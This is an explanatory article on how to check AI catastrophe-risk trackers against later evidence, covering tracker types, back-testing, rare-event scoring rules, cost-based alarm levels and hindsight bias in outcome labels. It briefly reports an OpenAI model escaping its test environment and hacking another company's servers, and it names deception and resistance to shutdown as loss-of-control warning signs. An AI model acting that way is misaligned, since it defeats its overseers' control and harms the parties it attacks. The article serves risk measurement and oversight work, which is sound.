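# Checking AI catastrophe risk indicators against later evidence of danger

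## What AI risk trackers report and what it means to check them

An AI risk tracker is a publication that periodically reports how much danger artificial intelligence poses. Universities, charities, research institutes and AI developers publish trackers, in forms that range from a clock face to a table of test scores. Each tracker uses at least one indicator, a published measure that should rise when the danger from AI rises. An indicator's value on a given date is its reading. Some publishers also set a level in advance and say that action is needed if a reading exceeds it. A reading above that level is an alarm.

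Few publishers have compared their earlier readings with what happened afterwards. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, lists validation among the least developed parts of the field. Readers can seldom tell from the published record whether a tracker was right or its readings had no connection with the danger.

### Five kinds of tracker

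How a reading could be checked depends on its type. Some readings are probabilities, some are only rankings, and some are expressions of a mood.

Warning clocks belong to the last group. The *AI Safety Clock*, published by the Swiss business school IMD, shows the school's overall judgement as minutes to midnight. In March 2026, IMD moved it to 18 minutes, down from 29 at its launch in September 2024 (IMD, 2026). The minutes don't measure any quantity, and IMD says the setting is symbolic and not a prediction, so no event could show that 18 was the wrong number. One could still check whether moves towards midnight tended to come before worse events.

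A composite index averages several measurements into one score. One example is the Risk Index published by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes it as the average of six tests for high-risk behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is safer. The scores only rank models, so a model at 40 did worse on the tests than a model at 20 but is not necessarily twice as likely to cause harm. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranks companies instead. In July 2026 it graded nine developers from C+ down to F on their safety practices, though the company with the best grade could still be building the most dangerous system.

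Incident trackers, such as MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, count reported events in which AI caused or contributed to harm. Estimating the probability of an incident from these counts also requires knowing how often people used the systems and what share of incidents were reported. The counts consist largely of ordinary crime. Of the 426 incidents that MIT attributes to malicious actors, 329 involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation.

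Expert panels estimate the probability of catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Its 272 experts estimated that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome in 2025–2030. Examples of catastrophe included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

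The fifth kind is the capability threshold, a level of AI ability at which a developer or government has said that stronger safeguards are needed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's version, which defines "critical capability levels" and promises early-warning tests with an "alert threshold". A model that crosses the alert threshold might reach the critical level before the next round of testing. This is an alarm in the full sense, with a date by which one can check it. However, the check would confirm only an ability, which Jackson and colleagues insist is a source of risk and not the risk itself, because harm also depends on who uses the model and how well the targets defend themselves. The indicator gives a yes or no about the model, without a probability of harm.

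### The basic terms, on ten invented cases

Suppose a tracker publishes, on the day each of ten new AI systems is released, the probability that the system will prove dangerous within a year. The tracker's publishers have announced beforehand that a probability of 50% or more counts as an alarm. A year after each release, reviewers give the system an outcome label, which is their verdict on whether it proved dangerous.

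| System | Reading | Alarm | Outcome label | Result | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | yes | dangerous | hit | 8 months |
| B | 80% | yes | harmless | false alarm | – |
| C | 70% | yes | dangerous | hit | 3 months |
| D | 60% | yes | harmless | false alarm | – |
| E | 40% | no | harmless | correct non-alarm | – |
| F | 30% | no | dangerous | miss | – |
| G | 20% | no | harmless | correct non-alarm | – |
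| H | 10% | no | harmless | correct non-alarm | – |
| I | 10% | no | harmless | correct non-alarm | – |
| J | 10% | no | harmless | correct non-alarm | – |

Three of the ten systems proved dangerous, so the base rate is 30%. The tracker raised an alarm before two of those three, which makes its sensitivity, the share of dangerous cases it caught, 67%. It raised four alarms in total, so its precision, the share of alarms that were followed by a dangerous case, is 50%. High sensitivity alone is easy to get, because raising an alarm for all ten systems would bring it to 100%, but precision would then fall to the base rate of 30%.

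The alarm level has to be set before the outcomes are known. In hindsight, an alarm at 30% would have caught all three dangerous systems with the same precision, three correct alarms out of six. But choosing that level depends on knowing the outcomes, so there is no reason to expect the improvement to hold for the next ten systems.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The four systems with alarms had an average reading of 75%, but only two proved dangerous, so the tracker overstated the danger at the top of its range. The other six had an average reading of 20%, and one (17%) proved dangerous, which is close. But ten cases are far too few to show whether the tracker is well calibrated. If system B had also proved dangerous, the observed frequency among the alarms would have been 75%, matching the average reading. Calibration applies only to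 readings that state probabilities, so it cannot be measured for a clock or a ranking, although either can have hits and misses once someone sets an alarm level for it.

Lead time is the interval between an alarm and the event it warns of, here eight months for system A and three for system C. It has to be counted from the day users could see the reading. *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance* (Mellor, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an indicator that moves two weeks before the outbreak figures but takes one week to reach the surveillance system, so in practice it gives one week's warning.

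### Back-tests and live tests

There are two ways to fill in such a table. In a live test, the publishers issue their readings first, and someone scores them once the outcomes are known. In a back-test, an analyst applies the indicator to past cases with known outcomes, using only data available at the time.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call the live test the gold standard, but it is slow. The Delphi panel's forecasts run to the end of 2030, and even then the result may be ambiguous. The panel gave each of 18 risks a more than 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, so it should expect about two catastrophes on average. If there were none, that would be evidence against the forecasts but would not refute them, since 18 independent risks of 10% each would all fail to materialise about 15% of the time. That outcome would be even more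 likely if the risks tend to occur together.

A back-test gives an answer immediately, but knowledge of the outcome can leak into it. Paleka and colleagues, who studied forecasts by AI language models, give the example "Will Queen Elizabeth II live to be 100?" A back-test run in 2025 uses questions whose answers are already known. Because she would have turned 100 in 2026, a forecaster can infer that the answer is no without knowing anything about her health. In one published set of test questions, at least 10% were trivial for similar reasons.

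Even when an indicator is computed from a formula, the person who designs it can reason back from known outcomes in the same way. Someone who builds an AI danger index in 2026 and tests it on the systems of 2023 knows which of those systems made headlines, and may choose the components accordingly. Hindsight can also bias the choice of cases. Paleka and colleagues point out that news reports favour things that happened over things that did not, and found that even weak classifiers could correctly answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in one set built from news articles. A list of AI cases drawn from the news will likewise include too few harmless systems. This inflates the base rate, and also precision, because the cases that would have produced false alarms are missing.

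### Data as they stood at the time

A back-test that uses today's version of the data is unreliable even if its cases were chosen honestly, because publishers correct their figures, sometimes years later. Paleka and colleagues cite the energy company Enron, which in 2002 drastically restated its earnings for 1998–2001. Many databases no longer hold the original numbers. An analyst who tests a bankruptcy indicator on the restated earnings is using information that no investor had at the time.

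McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, measured how much difference this makes. They tested whether extra data, such as medical insurance claims and Google searches for loss of smell, improved forecasts of COVID-19 cases in 306 US hospital regions between June and December 2020. They ran the test twice, first on data reconstructed almost entirely as a forecaster would have seen them on each forecast date, and then on the final, corrected figures. The corrected figures made the forecasts look up to 10% better and changed how the indicators compared. Two indicators built from insurance claims performed about equally on final data, but on the data available at the time, which is all a forecaster has, one clearly beat the other because its early figures needed less correction.

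Economists have argued for decades over the same problem with the US index of leading indicators, which combines series such as new orders, housing permits and stock prices that tend to turn before the economy does. In *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, Diebold and Rudebusch (1991) found that the index predicted industrial production well on revised data but poorly on the data available at the time. They suspected that its compilers had picked components for their fit to past recessions. In *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index*, McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2003) disagree on both points. They found that the index as originally published did improve forecasts of growth in a broader measure of economic activity, and they attribute most changes of component to better or discontinued statistics. They worked for the Conference Board, which publishes the index. They concede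 that the 1996 revision removed two false signals from the index's history and that they cannot rule out some fitting to the past. Both papers agree that the index should be tested as it was published at the time, but how well it predicts under that test is still open to argument.

AI measures are also revised. According to Globaia's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis re-scores all the models it has already tested whenever it changes its Intelligence Index, as it did in September 2026. Nobody in early 2023 could have seen the score that its chart now shows for that period. Keeping every version solves this problem. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* (Reinhart and colleagues, 2021) explains that the COVID-19 database behind McDonald's study stores with each figure both the date the event happened and the date the database reported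 it. An analyst can then recover what was known on any given day.

### Checking without a catastrophe

All of this requires dangerous cases to score, and no AI catastrophe is on record. If catastrophe is the outcome, every row of the table for real AI systems is marked "harmless". Sensitivity is then undefined, because calculating it means dividing by the number of dangerous cases, which is zero. Precision is zero for any tracker that ever raised an alarm, and a tracker that never raised one has made no errors. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, as Jackson and colleagues observe, while AI risk models exist to help prevent the events that would validate them. That leaves three indirect ways to check a tracker.

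One approach is to score proxy outcomes, which are milder events that happen more often. *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model under test escaped its test environment in July 2026 and hacked into another AI company's servers. This was not a catastrophe, but a tracker of loss of control, meaning AI that its operators can no longer restrain, should have shown a raised reading beforehand. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale that could be checked this way. Level 1 means that worrying behaviour, such as deception or resistance to shutdown, has appeared only in research settings, and Level 3 means repeated incidents in products on the market. Researchers could test whether Level 1 tends to precede Level 3, and by how long. The top of the scale is less useful as a warning, because Level 4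 already includes measurable harm and Level 5 harm at scale. Proxies could mislead on any scale, because the causes of small accidents may differ from those of large ones. According to Jackson and colleagues, the near misses that would make the best proxies are also poorly documented.

Researchers can also check a tracker by testing its parts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) builds its risk estimates from separate quantities, with test scores and similar measurements as indirect evidence for each. Experiments can test some of these quantities. For example, researchers can give novice hackers access to an AI model, measure the uplift (the improvement in their performance) and compare it with the figure that the risk model assumed. Jackson and colleagues recommend more such trials. But even if the estimate for each part is correct, the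 overall estimate can be wrong. An attack that needs three steps, each with a 10% chance of success, succeeds once in a thousand attempts if the steps are independent, but once in ten if they always succeed or fail together. A risk model that assumed independence would underestimate the second case a hundredfold, and testing each step separately would not reveal the error. Most current risk models assume independence. Jackson and colleagues consider this rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it.

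The last route is analogy with fields that have more events to count, such as the forecasting of civil wars, coups, epidemics and recessions. Forecasters there have decades of outcomes, which show how warnings fail and which testing habits make them look better than they are. Their success rates, however, can't be used to estimate how often an AI alarm will be right. A good record in forecasting coups shows only that warning of rare political events is possible. Even nuclear engineering, where analysts can largely list in advance the ways a reactor may fail, is an imperfect guide to general-purpose systems that people use in ways nobody listed.

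## How to score warnings of rare events

In the invented table, three in ten systems proved dangerous. Catastrophes, and many of the milder events that could serve as proxies for them, are far rarer. Scores that work at a base rate of 30% can mislead badly at 1%.

### Accuracy and precision

The most familiar score is accuracy, the share of cases the forecaster got right. Accuracy can mislead when events are rare, as the Early Warning Project's *Accuracy of Our Forecasting Model* explains for mass killing. Only about 1% of countries see a new mass killing begin in a given year, so a model that never forecast one would be right about 99% of the time but useless for warning.

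Suppose a tracker that does give warnings covers 1,000 cases, 10 of which are dangerous. It flags 80% of the dangerous cases (its sensitivity) and 10% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate).

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| No alarm | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The tracker is right in 899 cases, an accuracy of 89.9%, which is worse than the 99% it would score by never warning. Its precision is 8 out of 107, or about 7.5%. Because there are 99 harmless cases for every dangerous one, more than nine in ten alarms are false, even though the tracker raises no alarm in nine out of ten harmless cases.

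The general formula, with b for the base rate, s for sensitivity and f for the false-alarm rate, is:

precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

The same calculation is easier to do in odds. Before any alarm, the odds of danger are 1 to 99. An alarm multiplies them by s/f, here 0.8/0.1 = 8, which gives 8 to 99. The same tracker would have a precision of 47% if the base rate were 10%, and 0.8% if the base rate were 0.1%.

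Catching more of the dangerous cases would barely raise the tracker's precision, which would reach only 9% even if it caught all ten. To reach 50% precision while still catching eight, the tracker would have to cut its false alarms from 99 to 8, a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. The sensitivity figure is also uncertain because it rests on only ten cases. With eight hits out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true sensitivity runs from about 44% to 97%, and adding more harmless cases to the test would not narrow it.

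### AUROC and the precision-recall curve

Sensitivity and precision depend on the alarm level the publisher sets. To judge an indicator without choosing a level, analysts often draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible level. The area under that curve (AUROC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case had a higher reading than a randomly chosen harmless one, so analysts can calculate it by counting the pairs in which it did.

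The ten-system table has three dangerous and seven harmless systems, which make 21 pairs of one dangerous and one harmless system. System A had a higher reading than all seven harmless systems, C than six, and F than four. The dangerous system therefore had the higher reading in 17 of the 21 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.81.

Suppose there were ten copies of each harmless system, with the same readings. The base rate falls from 30% to 4%, but AUROC stays at 0.81 because it compares dangerous and harmless cases in pairs, regardless of how many there are of each. At the 50% alarm level there are now 2 hits and 20 false alarms, so precision drops from 50% to 9%. An indicator of rare events can therefore have a high AUROC even when most of its alarms are false. The Early Warning Project, for instance, reports an AUROC of 0.85 for a model whose precision was about 5%.

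Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, recommend the precision-recall curve for such data. It plots precision against sensitivity (also called recall), so it shows the false alarms that users would face at every level. An indicator that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the base rate, but its area under the precision-recall curve equals the base rate. The tracker's area under this curve is 0.72 in the ten-system table, compared with 0.30 for guessing, and 0.42 with the extra harmless systems, compared with 0.04 for guessing. Areas from data sets with different base rates are therefore comparable only if the base rates are also stated.

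In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute many researchers' conclusion that the precision-recall area is the better measure when events are rare. They prove that the two areas weight mistakes differently, and argue that the choice between them should depend on how serious the mistakes are, not on the base rate. In the ten-system table, a harmless system ranks just above a dangerous one twice: B above C near the top, and E above F lower down. Correcting either mistake raises AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86. The precision-recall area rises to 0.83 if B and C change places, but only to 0.76 if E and F do.

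That weighting is backwards for warnings of catastrophe. F is the dangerous system that raised no alarm, so moving it up the ranking matters more than correcting the order of B and C, which had both already raised alarms. McDermott and colleagues say that a measure should favour corrections at low readings when misses are much worse than false alarms, but neither area does this.

They also prove that if events are much rarer in one group of cases than in another, and the readings for that group are well calibrated, the correction that most improves the precision-recall area will almost always lie in the group with more events. A developer who used this measure to tune a combined index of AI fraud and AI-assisted biological attack would therefore mostly improve its warnings of fraud. It is safer to score each kind of risk separately, and to publish the numbers of hits, false alarms, misses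 and correct non-alarms at the announced alarm level alongside any area under a curve.

### Scoring the probabilities themselves

AUROC depends only on the order of the readings. If a tracker halved all its probabilities, its AUROC would not change, even though its users would think the danger was half as great. Two other scores depend on the actual values of the probabilities.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the system proved dangerous and 0 if it proved harmless. System A had a reading of 90% and proved dangerous, so it adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total. System B had a reading of 80% and proved harmless, so it adds 0.8² = 0.64. The average over all ten systems is 0.182. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

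The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For A that is −ln 0.9 = 0.11. For B, which the tracker gave a 20% chance of being harmless, it is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. The average for the table is 0.52, and lower is again better.

Both are proper scores, meaning that forecasters can expect their best result by stating the probability they really believe. With an improper score, they can do better by shading their forecasts. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025), who ran a contest in forecasting deaths from armed conflict, made properness one of the four qualities they looked for in a score (*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*).

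Proper scores can still differ greatly on rare events. The next table compares forecasters who each give the same probability for every case, when 1% of cases are dangerous.

| Constant forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0100 | infinite |
| 0.01% | 0.0100 | 0.092 |
| 0.1% | 0.0100 | 0.070 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| 10% | 0.0180 | 0.127 |

When an event has a 1% chance of happening, a forecaster who calls it impossible gets almost as good a Brier score as one who knows the base rate. On average, a wrong probability adds a penalty equal to the square of its distance from the right one, so a forecast of 0% adds only 0.0001. A forecast of 10% is nine percentage points off and adds 81 times as much. Anyone who ranks AI risk forecasters by Brier score should expect a very small penalty for dismissing the risk and a noticeably larger one for exaggerating it.

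The logarithmic score depends on ratios, so it heavily penalizes underestimating a risk a hundredfold. If a forecaster gives 0% to an event that then happens, the penalty is −ln 0, which is infinite, and the forecaster's average can never recover. That is defensible if the forecaster really meant that a catastrophe was impossible, but inconvenient in a contest, where one careless zero can wipe out an otherwise good record. Hegre and colleagues asked for each forecast as a sample of possible death tolls. They sorted the 1,000 values into 11 bins and added one imaginary value to every bin, so that a forecast giving no chance to what happened scores 6.92 instead of infinity. However, a score capped this way no longer distinguishes a forecaster who says one in a million from one who says never.

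Some trackers forecast a quantity, such as the number of incidents or the size of losses. The main score in the conflict contest, the continuous ranked probability score, extends the Brier score to such forecasts by adding up squared gaps over every possible value. Lower scores are better. Hegre and colleagues illustrate it with two forecasters and two observations, of 0 and 101 deaths. The first forecaster gives a 90% chance of 0 and a 10% chance of 101 both times, and scores 1.01 and 81.81, an average of 41.41. The second gives even chances of 0 and 120 both times, and scores 30 each time. The second forecaster wins, even though the first listed both exact death tolls as possibilities, because the first gave too little probability to 101.

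### Skill against a benchmark

A Brier score of 0.182 means little by itself, because the best attainable score depends on how predictable the events are. Forecasters therefore compare it with the score of a simple rule that anyone could follow:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / benchmark's score)

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 matches the benchmark, and a negative value is worse than the benchmark. For the ten-system table, a benchmark that always gives the base rate of 30% has a Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The tracker's skill is therefore 1 − 0.182/0.21, or 13%. Its skill on the logarithmic score is 14%.

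That benchmark has an unfair advantage because nobody knew beforehand that three in ten systems would prove dangerous. If the best guess at the time had been 10%, the benchmark would have scored 0.25 and the tracker's skill would be 27%. The publisher should fix the benchmark in advance, as with the alarm level, because the choice can double the apparent skill.

In the conflict contest, Hegre and colleagues compared the entries with several such rules. One forecasts zero deaths everywhere, another repeats the last observed figure, and a third uses a country's figures from the past 12 months as the range of what may happen next. These rules can be hard to beat. In their data, 87% of monthly country figures are zero, and in an earlier contest a forecast of no change beat most of the models on common measures.

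Many AI measures rise year after year, so a tracker's skill score depends heavily on which simple rule it is compared with. Where a measure has a steady trend, the right benchmark is a forecast that extends it. Suppose yearly incidents have gone from 100 to 150 to 225, a tracker forecasts 330 for the next year, and the actual figure is 340. A forecast of no change (225) misses by 115, and against that benchmark the tracker's skill, based on squared error, is above 0.99. A forecast that extends the 50% yearly growth (337.5) misses by 2.5, and against that benchmark the tracker's skill is −15, which means the tracker added nothing to what the past trend already showed.

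### Setting the alarm level from costs

A tracker that states probabilities doesn't need past disasters to set its alarm level. It needs an estimate of two costs. Let C be the cost of acting on one occasion, and L the loss that acting would avoid if the danger is real. Acting costs C whatever happens. Not acting costs L with probability p, which is p × L on average. Acting is cheaper on average whenever p × L is greater than C, so the rule is to act when

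p > C / L

If safeguards for one AI system cost $2 million and would prevent a $100 million loss, the alarm level is 2%. If they would prevent only $50 million of that loss, the alarm level rises to 4%.

Meteorologists have used this model for decades to decide, for example, when a frost warning justifies protecting a crop. Richardson's *Predictability and Economic Value* uses it to explore how a forecast's benefit varies between users. The benefit varies widely for the tracker with 107 alarms in 1,000 cases. The table below gives total costs in millions of dollars, assuming each unprevented danger costs $100 million and safeguards prevent the entire loss.

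| Cost of safeguards per system | Never act | Always act | Act on alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 | 211 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 307 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 414 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,270 |

If safeguards cost $2 million per system, following the tracker's alarms saves $586 million compared with doing nothing, even though more than 90% of the alarms are false. At $10 million per system, ignoring the tracker is better. At $100,000, the safeguards are so cheap that every system should have them, with or without an alarm. The tracker is worth following only if the ratio of the safeguards' cost to the loss (C/L) lies between 0.22%, the share of systems without an alarm that prove dangerous, and 7.5%, the share of systems with an alarm that do (the tracker's precision). An indicator with low precision can therefore still be useful when action is cheap relative to the loss.

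The benefit is greatest when C/L equals the base rate, as CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, notes in its account of the same model. At that ratio, the tracker achieves 70% of the saving that perfect forecasts would bring. This share equals the tracker's sensitivity minus its false-alarm rate.

Publishers of early warnings have often set the alarm level by trying many levels on past data and keeping the one that would have worked best. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017), in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, tested this practice for financial crises. They generated random events unrelated to the indicators. The fitted model still seemed to have some predictive power on the data used to build it, most strongly with only 100 observations. Choosing the alarm level in hindsight exaggerates this apparent power.

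Further simulations, in which the indicators did carry information, compared alarm levels tuned on past data with levels fixed from costs alone. The fixed levels did better on average on new data, though in most settings the difference was not statistically significant. They won only slightly more than half of the individual comparisons, but the tuned levels lost by larger margins than the fixed levels did. Fixed levels also make alarms easier to interpret, because if the publisher retunes a level every time new data arrive, the change can set off an alarm even when the danger is the same.

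The cost rule has three limits. It requires calibrated probabilities, so it does not apply directly to a clock or a ranking. For a large enough catastrophe, the alarm level is also too low to check. If acting costs $1 billion and would avoid a loss of $10 trillion, the alarm level is 0.01%, and no record of AI events could show whether a tracker's estimate of 0.01% should have been 0.1%. Finally, the rule minimises average cost over many decisions, which is little reassurance to a society that could suffer the loss only once.

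### The noise-to-signal rule

Economists who study currency crises had to score indicators that are not probabilities, such as export growth or the exchange rate. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) proposed a system that became a model for the field. An indicator gives a signal when it crosses a threshold, and the signal counts as correct if a crisis follows within 24 months.

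Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, sets out how they chose the threshold. Each month goes into one of four cells: A for a signal followed by a crisis, B for a signal with no crisis, C for no signal before a crisis, and D for no signal and no crisis. The analyst tries a range of thresholds and keeps the one with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio:

noise-to-signal = [B / (B + D)] / [A / (A + C)]

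The noise-to-signal ratio is the false-alarm rate divided by the sensitivity. For the tracker with 1,000 cases, it is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. A lower ratio is better, and an indicator that signals at random has a ratio of about 1.

Dividing the prior odds of a crisis by the noise-to-signal ratio gives the odds after a signal, and so the indicator's precision. *Early Warning System* (Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky, 2000) reports a ratio of 0.22 for its best indicator of currency crises, a real exchange rate far from its trend. A signal from this indicator raised the probability of a crisis from about 27% to 62%. The starting figure is high because every month in the two years before a crisis counts as a crisis month. If an AI indicator had the same ratio but the base rate was 1%, a signal would raise the probability to only about 4%.

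The noise-to-signal rule is seriously flawed as a way to choose the alarm level, because it can favor a level that misses most dangerous cases. Suppose the publishers of the 1,000-case tracker raise the alarm level until only two alarms are left, one correct and one false. The false-alarm rate is now 1 in 990 and the sensitivity 1 in 10, so the ratio falls from 0.125 to 0.01. That is a great improvement under the rule, but the tracker now misses nine of the ten dangerous cases. If safeguards cost $2 million per system, the total cost rises from $414 million to $904 million.

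The rule also tended to select extreme thresholds in practice. Edison repeated the original study on 20 countries, searching thresholds that put between 10% and 20% of months in the signal zone. For a large majority of indicators, the best threshold was 10%, the strictest the search allowed. Sarlin and von Schweinitz note that other researchers have found that the rule misses a high share of crises when crises are rare. Crises would normally be rare for an AI tracker too.

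Researchers also report the share of crises for which an indicator signalled at least once in the preceding 24 months. This share can be just as misleading, because it can make an uninformative indicator look good. An indicator that signals at random in 10% of months has a 92% chance of signalling at least once in any 24, if its signals are independent. In the tables of Reinhart and colleagues, the gap between domestic and foreign interest rates signalled before 86% of currency crises, but its noise-to-signal ratio was 1.00, no better than chance. The exchange rate, which had the best ratio, signalled before only 58%. Anyone who claims that an AI tracker warned of most major incidents should therefore also state how long each alarm remained in force and how much of the time at least one was.

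Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, argue that a ratio below 1 is necessary but not sufficient, since the remaining errors may still be unacceptable to the people who must act. They propose a loss that combines both kinds of error:

loss = θ × (share of crises missed) + (1 − θ) × (false-alarm rate)

Here θ is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much the user minds misses compared with false alarms. Ignoring an indicator gives a loss equal to the smaller of θ and 1 − θ, and the indicator is useful only if its own loss is lower. With θ at 0.5, the original 1,000-case tracker has a loss of 0.15, well below 0.5. The version with two alarms has a loss of 0.45, hardly better than having no tracker.

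When events are rare, even a θ of 0.5, which weighs the two error rates equally, treats a miss as far worse than a false alarm. With 99 harmless cases for each dangerous one, one miss changes the miss rate as much as 99 false alarms change the false alarm rate. Sarlin and von Schweinitz prefer to weight individual errors and include the base rate explicitly. Alessi and Detken (2014), in *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, object that results then depend too heavily on small changes in the weights. They are right that the results are sensitive at a 1% base rate, where treating a miss as 49 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 99 times, lowers the equivalent θ from 0.50 to 0.33. But that sensitivity comes from the rarity of the events, and leaving the base rate out of the formula only hides it. A tracker's publishers would do better to state how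 many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss, and show the results for a range of such numbers.

### What quiet years prove

With no catastrophe to score, the only direct evidence is the length of the quiet period, and it is weaker than it seems.

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 3%, and ten years pass without one. If the first is right, the probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.99 to the power of 10, or 90%. If the second is right, it is 0.97 to the power of 10, or 74%. The evidence favours the lower estimate by 0.90/0.74, or about 1.2 to 1. Someone who began by thinking the two forecasters equally likely to be right should now give the first a 55% chance of being right. The evidence would reach 10 to 1 only after about 113 years without a catastrophe.

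One catastrophe would be much stronger evidence. It is three times as likely in any year under the 3% estimate as under the 1% estimate, and about 54 quiet years would cancel that out. A decade without an event is still strong evidence against much higher estimates. Ten quiet years have a probability of only 3% if the annual risk is 30%, so they favour the 1% estimate over the 30% estimate by 32 to 1.

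The rule of three estimates the highest risk compatible with a record of no events. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, each with the same risk, the 95% upper limit on that risk is about 3/n. The limit is the risk that would leave a 5% chance of seeing no events, and the 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. A hundred years without an event give an upper limit of about 3% on the annual risk, and 300 years give about 1%. The approximation is rough for short records, giving 30% for ten years when the exact limit is 26%.

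Counting AI systems instead of years gives a larger sample, but the result is then the risk per system. After 300 harmless releases, the upper limit is 1% per release. At 30 releases a year, a 1% risk each time would mean a 26% chance of at least one catastrophe a year. The releases are also not independent trials with equal risk. Developers reuse methods from earlier models, so 300 releases may provide far less evidence than 300 independent trials. Later models can also do things that earlier ones could not, so a clean record for weaker systems puts no firm limit on the risk from stronger ones.

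## Deciding afterwards what was dangerous

The scores so far all assume that the outcome labels are correct. For AI, someone has to decide which past systems and events were dangerous, usually without a disaster to prove it. If those decisions are wrong, a tracker's score can be much higher or lower than it deserves.

### Four kinds of outcome label

| Outcome label | A case counts as dangerous if | What it captures | What it misses |
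|---|---|---|---|
| Realised harm | the system caused deaths, losses or damage | losses that actually happened | lucky escapes, and harm that a warning prevented |
| Near miss | serious harm almost followed | danger that luck or a last safeguard contained | events that nobody noticed or reported |
| Ability shown under test | the system did something dangerous in an evaluation | danger that exists before anyone misuses it | whether anyone would use the ability, and abilities the test failed to bring out |
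| Panel verdict | reviewers later judge that it was dangerous | evidence of every kind, including context | anything the reviewers don't know or misjudge |

Even realised harm, which looks like the most objective of these, requires someone to establish the cause. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists events that activists have used to argue that a technology is dangerous. One entry is the hypothesis that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. The pandemic killed millions of people, but AI Impacts calls its relevance to virus research "unclear" because nobody has established where the virus came from. Until somebody does, an indicator of laboratory danger can't be scored on the largest event in its field. The size of a harm can also be uncertain. The Chernobyl reactor accident killed about 30 people within three months, and the World Health Organization's estimate of about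 9,000 further cancer deaths is still disputed.

The choice of label can reverse a tracker's score. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and AI Impacts rates the harm as too small to measure. A warning about that reactor counts as a false alarm if only realised harm is labelled dangerous, but as a hit if near misses are too. The OpenAI model that escaped its test environment in July 2026 raises the same problem, since it showed a dangerous ability and arguably came close to something worse, but caused no catastrophe.

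Public alarm is a poor substitute for any of the four. AI Impacts reports that opposition to genetically modified crops rose by double digits in many European countries in the late 1990s, after the outbreak of mad cow disease. The disease came from feeding cattle meat-and-bone meal and had little to do with genetic modification.

A tracker's publishers should therefore choose the label when they set the alarm level, and report separate scores if they use more than one. They should also avoid a label that measures the same thing as the indicator. For example, an index built from test scores will almost certainly agree with a label based on abilities shown in tests, but that agreement is not evidence that either predicts harm.

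### How knowing the outcome changes the verdict

Near misses and panel verdicts depend on people judging how dangerous a past situation was. People who know the outcome tend to think it was likely all along, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

Fischhoff measured the effect in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Students read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between British troops and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible endings. One group read only the account. Each of four other groups also read a sentence naming a different ending as the one that had happened, so three of the four received false information.

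In all 24 comparisons, the students who had read that an ending happened gave it a higher probability than those who had read only the account, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The largest difference was for a British victory, which got 34% from students who had read only the account and 57% from those who had also read that it happened. Reading the ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The account mentions that British officers learned caution only after setbacks. Students who believed the British had won rated the importance of this fact at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1.

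Telling students to ignore the ending barely helped. The average difference was still 9.2 points when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, and 8.7 points when he asked them to guess the answers of other students who didn't know. The effect was also stronger for endings that had seemed unlikely beforehand, which is a problem for anyone labelling rare events.

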